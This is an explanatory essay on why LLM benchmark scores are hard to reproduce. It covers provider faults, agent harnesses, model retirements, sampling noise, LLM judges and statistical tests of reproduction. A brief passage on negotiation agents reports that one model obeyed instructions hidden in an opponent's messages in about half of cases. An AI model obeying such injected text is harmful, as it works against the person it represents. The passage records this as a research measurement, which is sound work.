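Microsoft's Azure had a similar problem. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a test in which Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The median score was 93.3% at six providers and 80.0% on Azure, a difference of four problems. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. Once this was fixed, Azure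 also scored 93.3%. The lowest score, 36.7%, came from CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models.

### Faults and rounding

Rounding alone changed Yuan and colleagues' greedy scores on AIME'24 by more than the gap between Azure and its competitors. Averaging over many runs mostly cancels these changes, but Azure's fault was still visible in an average over 32 runs because it shifted every run's score in the same direction.

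Provider faults therefore affect a published average more than rounding does. Epoch similarly calls the provider the largest source of variation in evaluation results, and describes the effect of splitting a model differently across GPUs as "measurable, but small". Faults were also more common with the newly released GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3, which is awkward for evaluators, who want to test a model as soon as it comes out.

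Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes more directly in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*. They ran three small models in five programs on one GPU, with greedy decoding. For Llama 3.2 1B, switching from the standard program to vLLM, which has different kernels, changed the scores by an average of 0.1 points. Switching to LangChain, which uses the standard program's kernels and weights but handles the prompt differently, changed them by 4.9 points.

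For Qwen2.5 1.5B, however, vLLM changed the scores by 2.5 points, which Masoudian and colleagues attribute to its kernels. That explanation is doubtful because the differences were significant on 10 of 11 measures, meaning changes in one direction clearly outnumbered those in the other. Rounding seldom causes such an imbalance, so an unnoticed difference in settings seems at least as likely.

### A different agent program

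A GPQA question needs no tools, so the provider can be the largest influence on the score. In tests of agents, the agent program usually matters more, because it determines the model's tools, its instructions, and often the sampling settings. Epoch found that changing only this program on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

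Epoch suggests using one simple program, such as mini-SWE-agent, to compare models. Measuring the most a model can do requires a full product like Claude Code instead. Adjusting the program separately for each model may raise the scores, but the adjustments may help only on that test.

Even the format of the requests can change scores. On tau-bench, where a second model plays the user, MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own API and the widely used format that OpenAI introduced. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API.

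Faults in test environments can also reduce the number of problems scored. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. A model that solved 334 of those would score 70.0%, but its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

### Checking a provider against the developer

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, began to test providers after users complained that Kimi K2 called tools unreliably. A tool call is a piece of structured text in which the model asks a program to do something, such as search the web. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to a provider and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's official API. For each request, it checks whether the model called a tool. The result is a standard measure of agreement called F1, which here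 works out as

F1 = 2 × B ÷ (P + M)

where P is the number of requests on which the provider's copy called a tool, M is the number for Moonshot's own, and B is the number for both.

Moonshot set the tolerance by running its official API several times. The runs differ somewhat because the model samples its tokens. For Kimi K2 Thinking, F1 averaged 76% and never fell below 75.8%, so Moonshot accepts anything above 73%. For an earlier model, K2 0905, the average was 84% and the threshold is 80%.

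In November 2025, most providers passed. Chutes scored 68.1% on K2 Thinking because its copy called a tool on 3,657 requests, while Moonshot's did so on 1,958. With those totals, Chutes could have scored at most 69.7%, even if its copy had called a tool on every request where Moonshot's did.

The threshold is looser than it looks, because a faulty copy that called a tool on all 4,000 requests would still score 66%, only 7 points short of passing. That score is 2 × 1,958 ÷ (4,000 + 1,958).

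A second measure is the share of tool calls that follow the format in the request. Moonshot's API scored 100% with K2 0905, while four providers scored between 72% and 73%. Those four probably lacked the "Enforcer", a component of Moonshot's service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains that it stops the model from choosing tokens that would call a tool the request doesn't offer. vLLM itself scored 76%.

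Neither measure compares the contents of the tool calls, so a provider's model could search for the wrong thing and still pass. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an independent version of the test, stores Moonshot's original tool calls so that a later version can make this comparison.

MiniMax has a similar test for its own models. It requires an F1 of at least 98%, because the lowest value in ten repeated runs was 98.2%. Some providers sort the fields in a tool's description alphabetically, which can confuse the model, so the test also has the model recall their original order. This check has no tolerance, because a correct copy of the model should always pass it.

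Knuth's TRIP test works like that last check, because nearly every number in its output has to match. Willison points out that such a test would be easy to write for language models if they were deterministic. Because they are not, one unexpected response doesn't prove that there is a fault. A statistical test needs many requests to detect a fault and misses any fault smaller than its tolerance, but a provider can pass it with any hardware and software that serves the model properly.

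Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the checks Moonshot later added. Many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported came from wrong sampling settings, so the new version first checks that the provider enforces the right ones. It then runs several benchmarks, including AIME 2025, whose long answers expose errors in stored calculations and losses from compression that short answers hide. Moonshot's API averages 98.4% on AIME 2025 over 32 runs. The procedure takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is a lot for a provider to repeat after every software update.

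### Closed models disappear

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer or the developer's partners, and only for a limited time. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's list give the retirement dates. Many model names include the date of the version, so the table can show roughly how long each one was available.

| Model version | Retirement | Months after the date in its name |
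|---|---|---|
| `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022` | 28 October 2025 | 12 |
| `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14 January 2027 | 26 |
| `claude-opus-4-5-20251101` | 22 January 2027 | 15 |

The first row is the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for which Anthropic and Epoch got scores 10 points apart. Researchers can no longer use Anthropic's API to find out why. After 11 December 2026, they will also be unable to use OpenAI's API to investigate GPT-5's 11-point differences on SWE-bench Verified.

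Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's services set their own retirement dates for Claude models, and OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, although its list shows only three for GPT-4o.

Providers also retire evaluation tools. OpenAI scheduled its hosted Evals service to close on 30 November 2026 and told users to move their tests elsewhere.

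### What a dated name fixes

A dated name should always lead to the same model until the name is retired, but some undated names move from one model to another. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, `chat-latest` points to the latest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI regularly changes which model that is. A score published under that name therefore soon describes a model that the name no longer points to.

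Even with a dated model name, users have to trust the provider, because outsiders rarely check whether the model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions a project that repeatedly ran benchmarks on five services but stopped after 40 days because of the cost. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes a cheaper method that compares the probabilities of the returned tokens over time. It can detect a change as small as one step of further training, but only 23% of the services the study could reach through OpenRouter returned these probabilities.

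To help users repeat an answer, OpenAI let them set a seed and included a "system fingerprint" in each response, a code that identified the server's configuration. If the fingerprint changed, the answers might change too. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* promised only "(mostly) deterministic" output, and Microsoft warns that longer answers are usually less repeatable even with a seed. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now marks both features as deprecated.

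Anthropic has removed the temperature setting from the latest version of its API. Requests that include a temperature get an error, so a library that sends 0.0 fails. This removes one difference between libraries, since everyone gets the same temperature, but it also means nobody outside the company can request greedy decoding.

### Preserved weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It didn't promise access, because the cost of serving old models grows roughly in proportion to their number. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, but the model remains available to paying users and to others who apply for API access. The company has not committed to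 do the same for other models. For most retired models, Anthropic can still rerun old tests, but outsiders have to rely on the published results.

Open models don't depend on such a promise, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can still run them after a provider stops offering them. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* announced the end of both gpt-oss models on the company's service, but their weights remain public.

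Results also depend on the software and prompt template used to run a model's weights. According to vLLM, a developer ran the published K2 0905 on Moonshot's 4,000 requests and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on the official API. The prompt template didn't declare one of its settings in a way that vLLM recognized, so the prompt ended without the marker for the start of the model's reply. After Moonshot corrected the template, the count rose to about 1,000.

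The template is in the same public folder as the weights, so people who downloaded "K2 0905" before the correction had different prompts from those who downloaded it afterward. Anyone who reports a score needs to name the exact revision of the folder. But the folder doesn't include the Enforcer or the step in Moonshot's API that renames earlier tool calls to suit the model. If Moonshot shut down its service, no one could reproduce its official scores from the weights alone.

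Reproducing a score also requires preserving the software that runs the weights. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) ran Qwen3.5-9B with greedy decoding in two common programs. Both programs gave a readable answer to 227 requests, and their answers were identical on 203 of them (89%).

For a closed model, the answers are the most useful thing to save, because anyone can regrade them after the provider retires the model. Epoch publishes a log of every question and response from its GPQA-Diamond runs, but nobody can tell from such a log how the model would have answered a different prompt.

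## Sampled and agentic runs

A retired model's saved answers show what it did on one occasion but not how well it usually did, because most models pick their tokens at random by design. Greedy decoding avoids this randomness but can make a model perform worse, as it may have done in Yuan and colleagues' tests. A sampled score estimates an average, so two people who run the same test correctly should expect different scores. To judge whether one has reproduced the other's result, they need to know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

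### Ten runs of the same agent

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this for agents that repair software. It tested every combination of three open models, two agent programs and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

Although nothing changed between the ten runs of each combination, the lowest and highest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The table shows two of the models. DeepSWE is Qwen3-32B with extra training for this kind of work.

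| Model and agent program | Temperature | Average score | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 points | 21.4% and 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 points | 19.8% and 25.2% |
| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 points | 28.8% and 32.4% |
| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 points | 18.2% and 21.4% |

Temperature 0 never reduced the spread in scores and increased it for some combinations. It also lowered DeepSWE's score by 11 points, so choosing it for repeatability would have meant measuring a weaker agent with no gain in precision.

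Token flips make greedy runs differ, and the differences grow in agentic runs because each command's output becomes part of the model's input. In one pair of greedy runs, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

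A steady average can hide such reversals. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early agent on a smaller set of these problems. The scores stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the problems in at least one run, so it must have solved many of those problems in some runs and failed them in others.

Bjarnason and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If an agent solved a problem in 6 of 10 runs, two of those runs picked at random include at least one success with probability 1 − (4/10 × 3/9), or 87%. Both are successes with probability 6/10 × 5/9, or 33%.

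With R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, DeepSWE solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% is more relevant to a programmer who can check the result and try again, and the 15.5% to someone who leaves the agent unattended.

### What more runs can average out

The spread between runs is only part of the uncertainty in a score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. Let pᵢ be the chance that the model solves question i in one run. If a test has n questions and the model answers each of them K times, the variance of its average score is

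[Var(pᵢ) + mean(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) ÷ K] ÷ n

The standard error is the square root of this. The term pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) measures how unpredictable the answer to a question is. It is zero for a question that the model always or never solves and largest, at 0.25, for one that it solves half the time. Averaging over K runs divides this term by K. Var(pᵢ) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. It isn't divided by K, because repeating the same questions can't show how the model would do on others, so only a larger n reduces its contribution to the standard error.

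Suppose a test has 198 questions, like GPQA-Diamond. A model always solves 120 of them, never solves 18, and solves each of the other 60 with a chance of 0.54. Its average score is (120 + 60 × 0.54) ÷ 198, or 77.0%. Only the 60 uncertain questions contribute to the spread between runs:

mean(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) = 60 × 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 198 = 0.0753

For one run, dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.95 points. Including Var(pᵢ), which is 0.1020, raises the total standard error to 2.99 points.

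| Questions | Runs | Run-to-run standard deviation | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | 1.95 points | 2.99 points |
| 198 | 8 | 0.69 points | 2.37 points |
| 198 | Unlimited | 0 | 2.27 points |
| 792 | 1 | 0.97 points | 1.50 points |

Eight runs of the short test require twice as many answers as one run of a test four times as long, but leave a much larger total error. If the goal is only to repeat the score on these 198 questions, however, the relevant error is in the run-to-run column, and it is smaller with eight runs.

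Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts prediction noise and data noise, and complains that evaluators often report one as if it were the total noise. Wang's examples include the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose confidence intervals cover only prediction noise, the variation between runs. Such intervals are enough when the questions matter for their own sake, as the open conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős do, but most benchmarks are supposed to measure a more general ability.

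To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 15.7 × (σ/δ)² runs of each agent, where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation. If σ is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, as Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate. Even with 36 runs, the experimenter would only learn that one agent is better on those 500 problems.

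The formula also assumes that questions are independent. Miller found that standard errors can be a third of their correct size when many questions concern the same passage of text. In an agent test, chance can raise or lower results across a whole run.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 runs of one agent on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that require outside tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the task results were independent, the expected standard deviation would be at most 4.7 points at that average. The excess could be due to chance, since there were only 23 runs, but it could also come from a problem that affects many tasks at once, such as a tool that stops working for an hour.

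### A seed repeats one draw

TeX's method could eliminate the spread between runs. If a model ran in exact arithmetic with a published seed, every laboratory would get the same tokens and the same score. But the comparison with TeX is weakest here, because a document's author needs only one particular set of line breaks, while a benchmark score is evidence about how a model generally performs. Repeating an identical run adds no new evidence about that.

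In the example with 198 questions, suppose that with the published seed the model solves 26 of the 60 uncertain questions instead of the expected 32. Every exact rerun on any machine then gives a score of 73.7%, although the model's average is 77.0%. About 6% of seeds would give a score this low or lower. Nobody could tell from exact reruns that this seed was unlucky.

A developer could also use exact arithmetic to make a lucky score look reliable. If they tried twenty seeds and published the best score, they could expect about 80.6%, and anyone who checked would get the same figure.

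The total standard error of that one repeatable run is still 2.99 points. With a fixed seed, the model always solves some of the uncertain questions and never solves the others. The run-to-run variance disappears, but the variance between questions grows by the same amount, and more runs can no longer reduce it. Miller gives this as one reason not to lower the temperature just to make scores steadier. Wang calls fixing the seed "brittle" because it works only on the exact same model. After a small update, the same seed gives a different draw.

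A related mistake is to read too much into close agreement between greedy runs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used three runs at temperature 0 to argue that two conditions performed equally well. The paper concedes that these runs are not independent samples, since they differ only through residual nondeterminism in the server and GPU. Their close agreement shows that the server is steady, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform on other draws.

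### What exact reruns are good for

Exact reruns are still useful for debugging. To fix an agent that fails once in fifty attempts, a programmer first has to make it fail again. With a recorded seed and exact arithmetic, the programmer can replay the failed attempt, change one line of the agent program and see whether the failure goes away. Vaghasiya and colleagues built Harness Lab, a tool that lines up two runs of a task and finds the first turn at which they differ. Under ordinary arithmetic that difference may be only a token flip, whereas under exact arithmetic it would have to come from something that had changed between the runs.

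Exact replay also lets an auditor check a score. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write their own agent programs for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar computer games. They replayed the recorded moves on their own machines and through the official service and compared the scores, which confirmed what had happened in each game. Replay could not show how typical those games were, so they also evaluated one finished program ten times. Its scores had a standard deviation of 4.0 points, while two rounds of revision had raised the average score across the whole study by only 2.8 points.

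Exact reruns are most useful for controlled comparisons. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested agents that negotiate on a person's behalf against an opponent that follows fixed rules. Liu started with a scripted agent and replayed its negotiations with one added sentence that revealed the worst terms its client would accept. The agent's average gain fell from 70% of what was achievable to nothing. Since everything else was identical, the added sentence must have caused the whole loss.

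Liu could not do this as cleanly with language models. The experiment used the same series of seeds throughout, but the server, vLLM, did not repeat its sampling exactly when it processed requests in batches. Exact arithmetic would have fixed this only up to the first token that the added sentence changed, because after that the same random numbers would apply to different text.

One seed would not have been enough either. With three seeds, Qwen3.5-9B obeyed instructions hidden in the opponent's messages in 57%, 46% and 47% of cases. A laboratory with exact arithmetic could publish all its seeds, so that others could check each run and see how much the scores vary.

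### Judges that change their minds

Many benchmarks have no answer key and use another language model as the judge. One is Arena-Hard, in which the judge compares two models' answers to the same prompt. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) studied the judge separately from the models it judges by keeping 500 pairs of answers fixed. A dated version of GPT-4.1 judged them three times on the same day at temperature 0.

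The total scores in the three runs were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but between any two runs, an average of 21.2% of the prompts switched among win, tie and loss. Of the 105 changes between the first two runs, 56 favored one model and 49 the other, so they almost canceled out. Changes were most common where the judge rated the two models about equally. Rerunning the judge changed the outcome on 43% of prompts that a separate run had scored as exact ties, but on only about 5% of those with a clear winner.

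Such a judge is good enough to compare two models, but not to label individual answers as acceptable or unsafe. Even a one-point change can change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. The three runs put the same model in 11th, 7th and 11th place out of 28.

A judge can become more repeatable without becoming better. When Yorke's instructions asked for a verdict without reasoning, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun, largely because the judge declared more ties. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and the score fell by 4.1 points.

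Other judges change their verdicts less often. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of individual verdicts changed. Yorke's rate may be higher partly because the two models compared were closely matched. With Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading models were the same in every run. Still, four to six of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate, mainly because the benchmarks have too few prompts, which a perfectly repeatable judge would not fix. Changing the judge had a larger effect than rerunning the same one. Of 15 expected results between pairs of models, 12 held in every run of the main judge, but only 8 held with all the judges that assessed them.

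### Testing a reproduction

For two sampled scores, a sensible test of reproduction compares the difference with a tolerance. Both sides use the same questions, so they can subtract one result from the other question by question. This cancels the differences in difficulty and leaves mostly the noise between runs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before running anything, choose the largest difference that would not matter in practice.
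2. Run the original and the reproduction on the same questions, several times each.
3. Average the differences between them and calculate a 90% confidence interval.
4. Accept the reproduction only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance.

Statisticians call this an equivalence test. It puts the burden of proof on the person who says that the results agree. A test for a significant difference puts the burden on the person who says that they differ, so a small, noisy experiment can easily miss a real difference. Kaplan (2026) makes the same distinction in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*.

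In the example with 198 questions, suppose the tolerance is 3 points. If each side runs the test once, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.95, or 2.76 points, and the confidence interval extends 4.5 points in each direction, so it can't fit within the tolerance even if the two scores are identical. With eight runs each, the interval extends 1.6 points in each direction, so the reproduction passes if the averages differ by less than 1.4 points. For a tolerance of 1 point, each side would need at least 21 runs.

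The test that the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 can detect a change even when there is only one run of each version. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for language models. The test uses only the questions on which the two versions disagree. Let b be the number that only the original solved and c the number that only the new version solved. If neither version is better, each of these questions is like a fair coin toss, so b should be close to half of b + c.

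In Solberg's GSM8K comparison of Qwen3-32B with its integer version, b = 54 and c = 31. A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time, so the integer version is probably worse. The difference is 1.7 points, with a 90% interval from about 0.6 to 2.9, so the two versions can be called equivalent with a tolerance of 3 points but not with a tolerance of 2.

A result can therefore be significantly different and still close enough. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, describes four models this way. Its tolerance is 10 points, which would be far too wide for comparing two leading models. The tolerance has to be based on how the score will be used and set before the result is known, because choosing it afterward would allow almost any result to pass.

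Before comparing a model with a faster version, Kaplan checks the test itself by comparing two ordinary sets of answers from the original. Their true difference is zero, so a clear difference would mean that the judge or the analysis is faulty. The comparison also shows how much agreement to expect. On 40 difficult problems with checkable answers, the original model got the same result both times on only 31, so a faithful copy could not be expected to agree with it on more. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that may have changed over time.

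These calculations can also show when chance is a poor explanation for a difference between scores. For example, Anthropic's and Epoch AI's GPQA-Diamond scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by 10 points. Even if Anthropic ran the test only once and the results on each question varied as much as the average score allows, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 3.5 points. The actual difference is almost three times that, which supports Epoch's suspicion that the settings differed.

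### What nobody can run again

Repeated runs estimate the right average only if the conditions stay the same, and live websites change, as they did for Terminal-Bench. Saving the pages helps as long as the agent requests only those pages. An agent that samples its tokens may search for something new, for which there is no saved reply.

Time limits can change a score even when the arithmetic is exact. A slow computer may produce the same tokens as a fast one and still run out of time before the last command. Limiting the number of tokens or steps instead would make the cutoff repeatable, but the score would no longer reflect how fast the agent works.

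When the scorer is a model judge, an evaluator can at least regrade saved answers. LiveMCPBench makes this harder because its judge writes a new list of criteria for each task in every run. Score differences across the 23 runs therefore combine changes in the agent's work with changes in the criteria. To separate the two, an evaluator would have to judge the same saved attempts several times with fixed criteria, and several times with criteria rewritten each time.

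The judge model can also become unavailable. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but Google's cloud service withdrew the older one during the study.
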